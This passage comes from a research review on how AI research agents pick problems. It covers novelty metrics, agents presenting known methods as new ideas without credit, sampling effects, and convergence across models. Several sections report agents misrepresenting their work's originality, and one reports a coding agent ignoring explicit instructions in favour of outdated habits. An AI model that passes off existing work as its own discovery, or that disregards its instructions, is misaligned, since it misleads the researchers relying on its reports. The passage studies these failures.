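Breadth is weak evidence about easy problems, however, since ideas can be as scattered as the FARS papers and still be small. Embedding distance is also a poor measure of how new an individual idea is. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested it on 93 research ideas that experts had scored for novelty. An idea's distance from the nearest earlier paper correlated only weakly with the experts' scores (between 0.157 and 0.333). They argue that a single embedding mixes up an idea's problem, method and findings. An idea that keeps the problem and changes the method can end up at the same distance as one that keeps the method and changes the problem, but that difference matters most for problem choice.

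### Future keywords and citations

Frontier alignment has a different weakness because it rewards popularity. Its target is the list of the next year's most popular topics, so an agent that proposed only important but neglected questions would score zero. The human authors also had an advantage, since they published after the seed papers and could read work that the agents' search tool excluded. However, the models may have been trained on later papers, which should have helped them. The result shows that agents' ideas match the next year's popular topics less well than human papers do, but not that the agents chose easier problems.

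The impact comparison is weaker still. Tang and Yang's formal definition scores both AI ideas and human papers by the average citations of their 20 nearest neighbours, but the caption of their results table describes actual citations for the human papers. If the caption is right, the comparison sets the neighbour average for AI ideas against the human papers' own citations, which are very different quantities. When Tang and Yang tested the neighbour average on 16,500 human papers, its correlation with a paper's own score was 0.155 (0.166 by a second formula). The two are related, but the neighbour average accounts for less than 3% of the variation in citations. Highly cited papers usually have less highly cited neighbours, so the human papers would probably have scored lower if they too had been rated by their neighbours.

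The pooled impact figure for AI ideas, 0.387, is lower than the figure for every one of the five frameworks. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so either Tang and Yang calculated the pooled figure in some other way or one of the numbers is wrong. If 0.387 is correct, it is still well above zero, the score of a typical paper, so the AI ideas fall among papers that were cited more than usual.

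GPT-5.4 is the only model whose ideas do not clearly fall short of the human papers on impact. Given the limits of the impact measure, this is only weak evidence that stronger models choose more important problems. But the impact result comes from the four smaller models, so it does not show that agents in general choose low-impact topics.

### One large model and four small ones

GPT-5.4 accounts for about 1% of the runs, so the pooled averages are almost entirely averages of small open-weight models.

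| Model | Breadth, AI | Breadth, human | Distance, AI | Distance, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.545 | 0.599 | 0.337 | 0.410 |
| Hermes 4 (14 billion) | 0.553 | 0.599 | 0.318 | 0.410 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 0.562 | 0.599 | 0.314 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3 (35 billion) | 0.572 | 0.599 | 0.319 | 0.410 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.518 | 0.585 | 0.289 | 0.411 |

Among the four open models, larger models generate broader ideas. GPT-5.4 breaks this trend, with ideas that are the narrowest and the closest to their seed papers. This is some evidence that the results are not just a limitation of small models, but it comes from one model and seed papers from one year.

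Other evidence suggests that the type of model matters. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) had scientists judge ideas that models derived from the scientists' own papers. It found that models without a reasoning stage produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range. Tang and Yang have no result for the newer GPT-6 models that Fujimura and Kanke used, so the size of the breadth gap for those models is unknown.

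The differences between fields don't follow a simple pattern. The table gives the AI score minus the human score for six of the twelve fields.

| Field | Breadth | Distance | Next-year keywords | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.028 | −0.088 | −0.052 | −0.028 |
| Computer science | −0.032 | −0.069 | −0.068 | −0.161 |
| Economics | −0.041 | −0.083 | −0.039 | −0.037 |
| Mathematics | +0.008 | −0.045 | −0.101 | −0.006 |
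| Medicine | −0.025 | −0.040 | −0.141 | −0.050 |
| Sociology | −0.045 | −0.037 | −0.119 | −0.109 |

Mathematics is the only field in which AI ideas were as broad as human papers, and the only one without a clear gap in impact. Sociology has one of the largest gaps in breadth but the smallest in distance. The fields do not rank in a similar order on the four measures, so agents don't seem to be simply more cautious in some fields than in others.

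The sizes of these gaps are also hard to reconcile with the pooled results. The pooled gap in distance is 0.088, as large as the largest of the twelve field gaps, so it can't be a simple average of them. The direction of the gaps is more reliable than their size. The AI ideas were closer to the seed papers than human follow-on papers were in all twelve fields, and less broad in eleven.

### New methods for old questions

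Tang and Yang identified the research question and technical methods in each idea and checked whether the five seed papers already contained them. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question absent from the seeds, while 90.4% had a method absent from them. The agents mostly kept the research question (*m*) and changed the methods (*s*), which is the pattern of an incremental idea. This is the finding most relevant to problem choice, though it doesn't include a human comparison.

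One set of seeds shows what this looks like. Its five papers concern machine learning on graphs, networks of connected points such as molecules or social networks, and in particular how information can travel between distant points. They propose random walks through the network, a form of attention based on polynomials, diffusion, and a matrix of relations between labels, and one argues that well-tuned older models are hard to beat. With Gemma 4 as the model, the five frameworks produced these ideas:

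- **Zero-shot:** replace the part of the random-walk method that reads the walks with polynomial attention.
- **AI Scientist:** read the random walks with a different type of sequence model, to save memory.
- **ResearchAgent:** combine random walks, polynomial attention and the label matrix in one system.
- **Agent Laboratory:** add a layer of polynomial diffusion to the older models.
- **Co-Scientist:** let each point in the network choose its own mixture of random walks and diffusion.

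The ideas from all five frameworks kept the original question of how to connect distant points. None of their ideas addressed, for example, whether real applications need such connections, or how a user could tell in advance which method a given network needs. Either question would have taken few resources to study, so a lack of resources doesn't explain why the agents didn't pursue them.

How often annotators judge a question to be new depends on how broadly they state it. Another seed set included a paper on cause and effect in video captions and a benchmark of how well AI systems use software tools. Co-Scientist proposed testing whether an agent changes its choice of tool when the causes of events in a video change. That question doesn't appear in the seed papers, but both of its parts do. An annotator will call it old if they state it as "Do models understand causes?" and new if they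 write it out in full.

Tang and Yang checked the labels by having three language models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, judge each idea independently. All three agreed on 74.0% of the labels for questions and 77.6% for methods. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.771 for questions and 0.809 for methods. They conclude that the labels are reliable.

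These figures make the agreement look better than it is, because one of the two labels is rare. AC1 and the more familiar kappa both measure agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible, but they estimate chance differently. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a medical study that uses both statistics, gives AC1's chance agreement between two labels as 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of cases that receive one of the labels. For research questions, the reported figures imply that the models marked about 14% of ideas as having a new question. Two annotators who each marked 14% at random would agree on 76% of ideas, and any two of the three models agreed on about 83%. Kappa uses the 76% as its estimate of chance agreement, so it is only about 0.28 for questions. For methods, it is about 0.32.

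Kappa can be low for a rare label even when annotators agree well. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends AC1 for that reason, but warns that AC1 can't be read on the scale people use for kappa. More directly, when one model marks an idea as having a new question, a second model agrees only about four times in ten. The labels are therefore a poor guide to which ideas have new questions, and a study of what those ideas have in common would need better labels.

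The overall proportions are more reliable than the individual labels. The average rate of 14% for new questions is close to the 10.5% in the main analysis and far below the rate for new methods, which is about 88% based on the agreement figures. The earlier version of the study found a similar rate for questions. It reduced ideas and seeds to short phrases and counted two phrases as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.87, a threshold Tang and Yang chose by inspecting examples. By that test, 85.1% of ideas repeated a question from the seeds. The three checking models could still make the same mistakes, since the same model families wrote most of the ideas and no person labelled any of them, but those mistakes would have to be very common to reverse the result for questions.

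The figure for methods is less stable. In the earlier version, 62.6% of ideas contained a method already in the seeds, which is hard to compare with 90.4% because one idea can combine old and new methods. A small change was also enough for a method to count as new. For example, "adaptive label smoothing" counted as new when the seeds had "label smoothing", a standard training technique. In both versions, a new method is only one that is missing from the five seed papers, so it may be well known elsewhere.

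There is no human figure to compare with the 10.5%. Most human papers also take their question from earlier work, and probably only a minority ask one that is absent from five closely related papers. The closest comparison is in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, which reports a study of 936 agents that chose their own hypotheses within themes set by people. In that study, 89% of human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Because this criterion combines questions and methods, the result supports the view that agents' work is less original but doesn't show whether people ask new questions more often.

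## Known methods presented as new ideas

An agent or a reviewer can mistake a well-known method for a new one when the agent renames it, applies it to a related task, or describes its steps in new terms. The risk is probably greatest in engineering and the natural sciences, where the agents that Tang and Yang studied almost always kept the existing question, so any claim to originality depended on the method.

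### How new wording hides an old method

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, deliberately disguised existing papers as new ideas. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each of 95 machine-learning papers that first appeared after March 2026 into four research proposals, each more heavily disguised than the last. The first only changes the voice, and the second paraphrases the text. The third gives the work a different motivation, reorders its contributions and drops the method's name. The fourth starts from a different theory and makes the numbers vaguer. At most 2% of the six-word sequences in a proposal could also appear in the original paper.

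Liu and colleagues then placed each original among up to 19 similar papers and ran the novelty checks of several research agents on the 380 proposals. A check that compares words caught only 85 of them. The first AI Scientist's check, which has a language model read the papers, rejected all 380 when the model was Sonnet 4.6. Some of those rejections did not depend on the original, because the check still rejected 91 proposals after the researchers removed the original from the pool. But it named the right paper in 292 cases, so a fairly recent model can usually recognize a disguised method when the original is among the papers it reads.

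In real use, the agent has to find that paper among millions, and it searches with its own terms. An agent that calls its method a "resonance graph" will search for papers about resonance graphs. Liu and colleagues used fixed pools of papers, so they did not test this step.

A known method presented as new may also do unusually well when an agent ranks its ideas. A judge has good reason to score it high for feasibility because someone has already made it work, and a judge that doesn't recognise it will score it high for novelty too. A new idea seldom gets high scores for both, because there is little evidence yet that it will work. This is an inference from how the scores work, not a measured effect.

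### Fifty documents and thirteen experts

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for copied methods in 50 research documents written by AI. Most came from an agent that Chenglei Si and colleagues had built in 2024, and which had done very well in an ordinary evaluation, where human judges rated its ideas as more novel than ideas written by people. Gupta and Pruthi told their 13 experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source. Each expert picked the three of five proposals closest to their own field, and often spent more than an hour on one. They scored the overlap from 1 to 5:

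| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two existing papers step by step |
| 4 | A large part of the method comes from two or three existing papers, without credit |
| 3 | The method clearly resembles existing papers but does not match any small group of them |
| 2 | The method slightly resembles existing papers |
| 1 | The method is completely new |

Gupta and Pruthi counted a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism. They emailed the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied to ask whether they agreed, and afterwards lowered four scores by two or more points. After these changes, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) still had a 4 or 5. The share is 36% if claims that no source author had confirmed are included. None of the copied documents credited its source.

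The 24% comes from only 50 documents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. Ten of the documents were examples that the developers of Si's agent and of the AI Scientist had published. Gupta assessed these ten himself in an early phase of the project, gave six of them a 4 or 5, and adjusted the scores after hearing from the source authors. If all six were confirmed, the other 40 documents contained only six confirmed cases, or 15%. The published examples may therefore have raised the rate, since developers presumably publish their most impressive results and an unrecognised copy of a good method is likely to look impressive.

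### One method in two vocabularies

Gupta and Pruthi match one AI-written proposal to an existing method for judging how far to trust a language model's answer. The proposal has the model answer the same question several times, measures how well the answers agree, and builds a "resonance graph" from the results. The existing method uses a "weighted adjacency matrix" for the same purpose.

Suppose the model gives three answers, A, B and C. A and B are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.9, while C has a similarity of 0.1 to A and 0.2 to B. The matrix is a table of these numbers:

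| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | – | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 0.3 |

The graph has three points joined by lines weighted 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Adding the weights of the lines that meet at each point again gives 1.0, 1.1 and 0.3. Anyone can turn such a table into a graph and back without losing information, so renaming this step doesn't change the calculation. Someone who knows the field will see this quickly, but a search for "resonance" probably won't find the older paper.

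In another pair, the AI-written paper was by the first AI Scientist and proposed DualDiff, a diffusion model (a model that generates data by removing noise in steps) with two "expert" networks and a component that sets how much each contributes. Gupta and Pruthi matched it with the Switch Diffusion Transformer, a human-designed image generator that also divides the work of removing noise among experts. The AI Scientist tested its version on small two-dimensional datasets, so it had both renamed the method and applied it to an easier task.

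Byeongjun Park, who led the work on the Switch Diffusion Transformer, said that the AI-written paper on DualDiff closely resembled his own but was not similar enough to count as plagiarism. The AI Scientist's developers replied that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions that human authors also commonly make. The missing citation may have been an innocent mistake, but if DualDiff's main component already existed, its contribution is at most a variation.

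### Why the detectors failed

These documents had passed the agents' built-in plagiarism checks. To test other tools, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model copy the ideas of known papers. None of the three tools they tried detected the copying reliably: Turnitin (a commercial service that compares a text with a large database), OpenScholar (which answers questions from the scientific literature), and a language model connected to Semantic Scholar.

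Catching a copied idea requires finding the likely source and then comparing the two methods. Gupta and Pruthi found that the first step was the bottleneck. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' results, in which the checks did much better because the source was already in the pool. Tools that compare wording can also miss a paraphrase because it shares few phrases with the source. The organisers of PAN, a yearly competition in text forensics, write in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) that methods based on overlapping text have become less relevant for detecting plagiarism. A plagiarised paragraph may also merge several paragraphs of the source, so there may be no single passage to match.

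### Standard techniques that passed as new

An agent can also fail to recognise an old method that has kept its old name. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first AI Scientist with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems. Their starter code predicted film ratings with matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers. The system also needed two seed ideas, and Beel and colleagues supplied ones that were already in the literature. One was to adjust the learning rate (the size of each training step) automatically, and the other was e-fold cross-validation, a recent way to test a model with fewer repeated training runs.

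The AI Scientist produced ten more ideas and marked all twelve as novel. The ten included micro-batching (processing the training examples in small groups) and hybrid matrix factorisation, both well-known techniques. Several others applied an existing technique, such as pruning (removing parts of a model that contribute little), to matrix factorisation. Beel and colleagues consider these incremental even where nobody had tried that exact combination.

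Earlier papers on e-fold cross-validation used that exact term and were available on Semantic Scholar, but the system's finished manuscript did not cite them, so new vocabulary cannot explain the omission. Beel and colleagues blame the system's search, which matches keywords without bringing the results together. The novelty check also marked an idea as novel whenever it found no clear match, so a poor search made an idea look more original.

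This evaluation covered one topic, one dataset and one template, and in earlier trials the system had sometimes rejected ideas as already known. Its code for micro-batching never ran, so it did not write a paper claiming the technique as a discovery. It still spent part of its budget trying to implement a standard technique that it had mistaken for new research.

### AgentRxiv's own inspection

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) examined the novelty of their own system's work. The system's agents publish papers on a server, also called AgentRxiv, and read each other's. The agents' task was to improve a small model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems through better prompts and reasoning techniques. The first series of 40 papers introduced methods such as Dynamic Critical Chain Prompting and Meta-Mirror Prompting, and later Meta-Mirror Prompting 2. The best method, Simultaneous Divergence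 Averaging, raised accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%.

Three plagiarism detectors found no plagiarism in the abstracts of the best papers. When Schmidgall and Moor read the papers, they saw some novelty but judged the methods to be "primarily perturbations of existing algorithms". In Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, for example, the model reasons along several paths and uses signs of confidence to combine the answers. An older technique called self-consistency also samples several paths, then takes the most common answer. The agents had read about it while preparing the project. A literature search also found a method called Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, which, judging by its name, also adds confidence to self-consistency.

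Schmidgall and Moor still think the method may be a new contribution, because its implementation and combination of techniques differ from earlier ones. In their main results, they compare it with asking the question directly and with asking for step-by-step reasoning. The gain may therefore come mostly from sampling several paths, which self-consistency already did. A comparison with self-consistency at the same cost would show whether the agents' changes added anything.

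They inspected the papers without counting how many were perturbations, and the task they set (better prompts for one benchmark) made variations on known prompting techniques likely. But they had no reason to play down their own system's originality, so their judgement that it mostly varied existing methods is credible.

### Did the experts find too much?

The peer reviewers of Gupta and Pruthi's paper objected that experts who are told to presume plagiarism will find more of it. Gupta and Pruthi replied that people also find more bugs in a program when they assume it has some, and that others can then confirm the bugs objectively. The comparison works well for a score of 5, where anyone can line up the steps of two methods, but less well for a 4, because experts can reasonably disagree about how much borrowing is "significant". Source authors are a useful check, though they may be biased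 because they like to see their influence recognised. Some scores fell after the e-mails, which suggests that at least some source authors judged fairly.

The instructions may also have corrected the opposite error, since Gupta and Pruthi found copied methods that experts in earlier evaluations had missed. Some documents with low scores may also have been copies, because an expert can miss a source in a search of about an hour.

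A more serious problem is that the experts did not examine any human-written papers. Human authors also reuse methods under new names, so without a comparison, the 24% may be mostly the normal rate for machine learning. When a reviewer pointed this out, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to search the peer reviews of 990 human papers from four conferences in 2016 and 2017 for complaints that amounted to a 4 or 5 on their scale. The rate was about 3% overall, ranging from 0.8% at one conference to 6.3% at another.

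This comparison favours the human papers, because the conference reviewers were not told to look for plagiarism, and Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that experts without that instruction overlook it. Under the same search, the human rate could be well above 3%, though nobody knows whether it would reach 24%. Data from Liu and colleagues shows that disputes over reuse are fairly common among human papers. Using reviews for the ICLR conference in 2022 and 2023, they collected 160 papers for which a reviewer had said that an earlier paper already established one of the contributions. The conference accepted 62 of them. This shows that a paper that reuses one known contribution often has enough new material to be good, though it doesn't measure how often people copy.

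A fair test would mix human and AI-written documents and give the experts the same instructions for both. It may be hard to hide which documents are AI-written, since Gupta and Pruthi found that a classifier could tell titles and abstracts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet from human ones with 98.6% accuracy.

### Copying and rediscovery

Plagiarism usually means using someone else's work without credit. Overlap alone does not show this, because an agent might arrive at the same method independently. Si's agent retrieved related papers before writing, but it was instructed not to copy them or build on them. The model might still have learned the method from its training data, and no one can check this from the finished text.

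Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that models sometimes independently reach the same next idea as human researchers. Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ended in January 2026, wrote 3,000 proposals based on 30 earlier papers. In 407 of them, another model found at least one contribution that appeared in papers from after March 2026 but not in the closest earlier papers. Sonnet 4.6 is unlikely to have copied these later papers, since they came out after its training data ended. The exact count depends on the second model's judgement.

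Whether an agent copied a known method or rediscovered it matters for credit and blame, but less for the agent's choice of problem. Either way, the agent uses its budget on something already in the literature, and a better search could have prevented that.

### What has changed with newer models

Gupta and Pruthi's 24% figure and Beel and colleagues' twelve ideas come from agents built on 2024 models. They can't be used to estimate how often an agent with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would present known methods as new ideas, and the 2026 studies do not measure that rate.

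In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) compared five ways of generating research plans, including GPT-5.1 Deep Research and a procedure built on Gemini 3 Pro. Six experts scored five plans each for novelty on a scale from 0 to 5. The two best methods averaged 4.17, while a procedure in which the model criticises and revises its own draft averaged 2.17. Saraogi and colleagues conclude that workflows with several steps can reduce plagiarism.

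They acknowledge that nobody searched for sources, so their data do not support that conclusion. Si's agent had also received high novelty ratings before Gupta and Pruthi's experts looked for the papers behind its ideas. The comparison also uses only five plans, so a workflow's score may reflect the topic of its plan.

Newer models may also make the opposite error and treat a new research question as one that people have already studied. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) describes this error and covers 22 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had to say whether someone had already studied a given question, once in its own words and once with a forced yes or no. Two language models classified the free answers and agreed on 87% of them, but that does not prove they were right. An agent that makes this error would discard some new ideas in its novelty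 check, and it could still let an old method through if its search never found the original paper.

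## Imitation of the typical published paper

The simplest explanation for why agents stick to known questions and methods is the text that language models learn from. During pre-training, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of writing. When it later writes, it continues a text the way similar texts usually continue. On this account, the typical machine-learning paper takes an existing task, adds a component to a known method and reports a gain on standard benchmarks, so a model that has to come up with a paper will most likely come up with one like that.

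### From likely words to common papers

This explanation is incomplete, because imitation alone doesn't make a model more conservative than its sources. A perfect predictor that sampled each continuation in proportion to its probability would produce bold papers as often as they appear in its training data. The usual settings for generating text can push a model further towards common types of paper.

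One setting is the temperature, *T*. If option *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the model chooses it with probability

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / the sum of *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*) over all options *j*

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability from unlikely options to likely ones, and close to 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely option. A top-p cutoff keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, and drops the rest. The table applies each setting to an invented literature with five types of paper.

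| Type of paper | Share of the literature | After a top-p cut at 0.9 | At temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New component, gain on a benchmark | 50% | 52.6% | 76.9% |
| Known method on a new task | 20% | 21.1% | 12.3% |
| New benchmark or dataset | 15% | 15.8% | 6.9% |
| Explanation of why a method works | 10% | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| New question | 5% | 0% | 0.8% |

An agent that samples ten ideas in the proportions found in the published literature has a 40% chance of including at least one new question. Sampling at temperature 0.5 lowers the chance to 7%, and the top-p cutoff then lowers it to zero.

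These settings act on single tokens, not on types of paper, so no real model will follow the table exactly. But the opening words of an abstract limit what can sensibly follow, so a slight preference for likely words may add up to a strong preference for likely types of paper.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term "generative monoculture" for model output that varies less than the human writing in the training data. This narrowing can be useful, for example when a model writes mostly correct and fast programs. But where no option is clearly preferred, as is probably true of research topics, it limits the range of methods, topics and ideas.

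### Projects that never became papers

Published papers are also an unrepresentative sample of what researchers try. According to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, publishing favours conclusions over process, positive results over negative ones, and ideas that fit the prevailing theory over those that challenge it. Suppose researchers start 1,000 of the invented tweaks, each with a 0.6 chance of success, and 1,000 of the ambitious projects, each with a 0.05 chance, and publish only the successes. They would publish about 600 tweaks and 50 ambitious projects, so ambitious projects would be half of all attempts but less than 8% of the papers.

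A model trained on those papers gets few examples of ambitious plans, so it should rarely write one. But every plan in the papers worked. In them, ambitious projects never fail and are worth twenty times as much as tweaks, so an agent that weighed risk against value using only the papers would take too many risks. Survivorship bias can therefore explain why an agent's first plans are modest, but not why it would avoid risk.

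The lack of published failures may still also favour small steps, because a model that has rarely read about the limits of a standard method has little reason to look beyond it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) quotes Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 Pro on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They found models "overly confident in the power of existing methods" and were not surprised, because mathematicians seldom write down why an obvious strategy fails.

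There is some evidence that records of failure matter. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites a 2016 experiment by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed attempts to synthesise crystals. The model then chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. The paper also cites Ding and Li (2025), who found that language models in simulated research could extend known results step by step but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. This is what one would expect if the models had read too few failures. But Ding and Li's result could have other causes, and Raccuglia's model predicted reactions rather than choosing research problems.

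The same paper makes a stronger claim, that the most important results lie outside the pattern of published work and that a model that has learned the consensus will be biased against them. Its example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern that crystallographers thought impossible. It argues that a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern. But Shechtman's field was hostile to the finding for years, so the example doesn't show that models defer to consensus more than people do.

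### Old commands and familiar file formats

Trehan and Chopra provide the most direct observations of agents falling back on their training data. They built a pipeline of six agents and tried four times to take an idea to a finished machine-learning paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas and plans, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

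In three of the four attempts, Trehan and Chopra list "bias on training data" among the main problems. Their examples include the following:

- Claude Code kept using an outdated command to make files available on Modal, a cloud computing service, although its instructions and the current documentation said otherwise.
- It had instructions to search for the latest version of a software library for the card game Hanabi. It skipped the search and installed version 0.5.2.
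- It loaded HarmBench, a dataset of harmful requests, as if the columns had the standard names "Prompt" and "Response", and ignored the dataset's actual fields.

Trehan and Chopra responded by adding library documentation and specific instructions at the coding stage, but this helped only partly. When an error came up, the agent often attributed it to the library and went back to the old version.

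These cases are good evidence that a familiar pattern can override an explicit instruction, though Trehan and Chopra could only presume that the pattern came from training data. They are weak evidence about how agents choose problems, because every example concerns a command, a library or a file format. The agents also had little say in which questions they studied, since the pipeline generated ideas by combining two papers, and people chose the four to pursue after consulting the papers' authors.

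The four attempts also illustrate survivorship bias. The three failed projects required training complex models or coordinating several agents, whereas the successful one only sampled answers from existing models and measured how much the answers varied. A language model later trained on the conference's proceedings would be exposed to only the simplest of the four projects, unless its training data also included Trehan and Chopra's account of their failures.

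### When different models give the same answer

If a shared literature shapes all models, different models should come up with similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) tested this for open-ended questions in general. Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 questions that people had asked a chatbot, such as a request for a motto, and report detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered every question 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They measured how similar the answers were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

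In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

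Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than answers to unrelated questions. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and picked out pairs that answered the same question with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so the models still converge somewhat, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

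Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had asked people the same questions. "Time is a river" goes back to Heraclitus, so a model that chooses it may be imitating people faithfully. Likewise, two models that both propose a small change to a known method may only be doing what most researchers would do. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that conclusions about model similarity can change drastically with the baseline and with the set of models and questions. Human answers do exist for standard creativity tests, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found models' answers much more alike than people's.

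*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* reports an experiment closer to research, in which 12 models from four providers each read 102 papers on materials science and biology and proposed ten new hypotheses to extend each paper. For the materials papers, hypotheses from different providers had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. For biology, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. The estimated effective number of distinct hypotheses in a set of ten for materials was 2.9 when one model wrote all ten and only 3.6 when ten different models each wrote one. Asking more models therefore added little variety, but this experiment also has no human comparison.

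*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* compares ideas that a Qwen and a DeepSeek model produced from the same earlier works with the idea of the human paper that built on those works. The two models' ideas had an average similarity of 0.83 to each other, while the human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to the Qwen idea and 0.78 to the DeepSeek idea. The human researchers knew far more than the few abstracts the models received, which probably explains part of the difference.

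Even if the convergence is real, training data is only one possible cause. Jiang and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but their candidates include pre-training data, post-training, memorisation and contamination with other models' output. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that researchers have most consistently identified post-training as the cause.

### Models do not copy the published mix

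The comparison with human papers can also test whether agents imitate the typical paper. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* sorts ideas into seven types by motivation, such as a missing explanation, a risk of failure or a shortage of resources. Another type, the bridge, is motivated by a gap between separate lines of work. Only 12.1% of the 11,683 human ideas were bridges, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas from nine models.

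If models only exaggerated what is common in the literature, they should produce fewer bridges than people do. An equal share for each of the seven types would be 14.3%, and bridges make up less than that among the human papers. By the formula above, lowering the temperature always shrinks a type that starts below the equal share. The models instead produced four to five times as many bridges as people did.

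The models' ideas also differ from the typical paper in the kind of change they propose. "Integrate" was the main operation in 34.2% of the ideas from two models and 2.35% of human ideas. "Replace", meaning swapping one part of a method for another, was the main operation in 0.92% of the models' ideas and 9.13% of human ideas. Changing one component of a known method is therefore probably more typical of human researchers than of these models, which more often combine two known things.

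This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, but not a weaker version in which models imitate other kinds of text. The human papers came from leading machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, but models learn from much more than that. A model also continues the text in its prompt, and when the prompt contains a list of related papers and a request for a new idea, a plan to connect those papers may well be the most likely continuation. The same preference appeared with other prompts in the study, which counts somewhat against this reading. The weaker version is also hard to refute, because almost any habit of a model resembles some kind of text. It makes a testable prediction only if someone specifies in advance which texts the model is imitating.

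Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, a small model that can work with or without a reasoning stage, raised its share of bridges from 49.7% to 71.1%. The training data was the same in both cases, so how the model arrives at its answer also matters. The effect may not be general, since Evans found a wider range of ideas from reasoning models.

### Repeated proposals and what lies behind them

Repetition across separate runs is indirect evidence for imitation, because a model that favours the most likely ideas should keep returning to them. Fujimura's agent repeated several candidates in runs that had no access to each other's output. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a stronger case, in which several agents independently proposed research questions for a physics laboratory. Another agent, acting as principal investigator,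 could reject a whole batch and write criticism for the next one, but 52 of the 56 proposals still followed similar unsuccessful directions.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that researchers who wrote two papers examined agents' work on their research questions. For both papers, they said the agents' candidate hypotheses resembled their own initial approaches. The agents may have been imitating what researchers usually try, but a competent newcomer would probably start there too.

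The same studies contain evidence that models can produce a wider range of ideas than their first answers show. Once the physics system excluded the repeated directions, nine new proposals covered seven directions that had not come up before. Fujimura's revised instructions moved nearly all candidates to new subjects, although the revision changed more than one sentence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request, for example by telling the model it is a poet known for startling imagery, reliably made the answers more varied. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%.

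This is all consistent with imitation, because a model that predicts text should change its prediction when the preceding text changes. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that models propose typical projects because they have learned nothing else. Unusual projects have a low probability, but a different prompt can make them more likely.

Changing the subject may be easier than changing the size of the step, though. With its new instructions, Fujimura's agent still chose a modest computation. Tang and Yang's agents mostly kept the question in their seed papers even when the prompt asked for something unlike anything seen before. With Schaeffer and colleagues' rewordings, the number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but the increase could be chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompting made individual ideas more novel, but different models still proposed similar ideas,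 mostly digital and technological solutions.

### Changing only the training text

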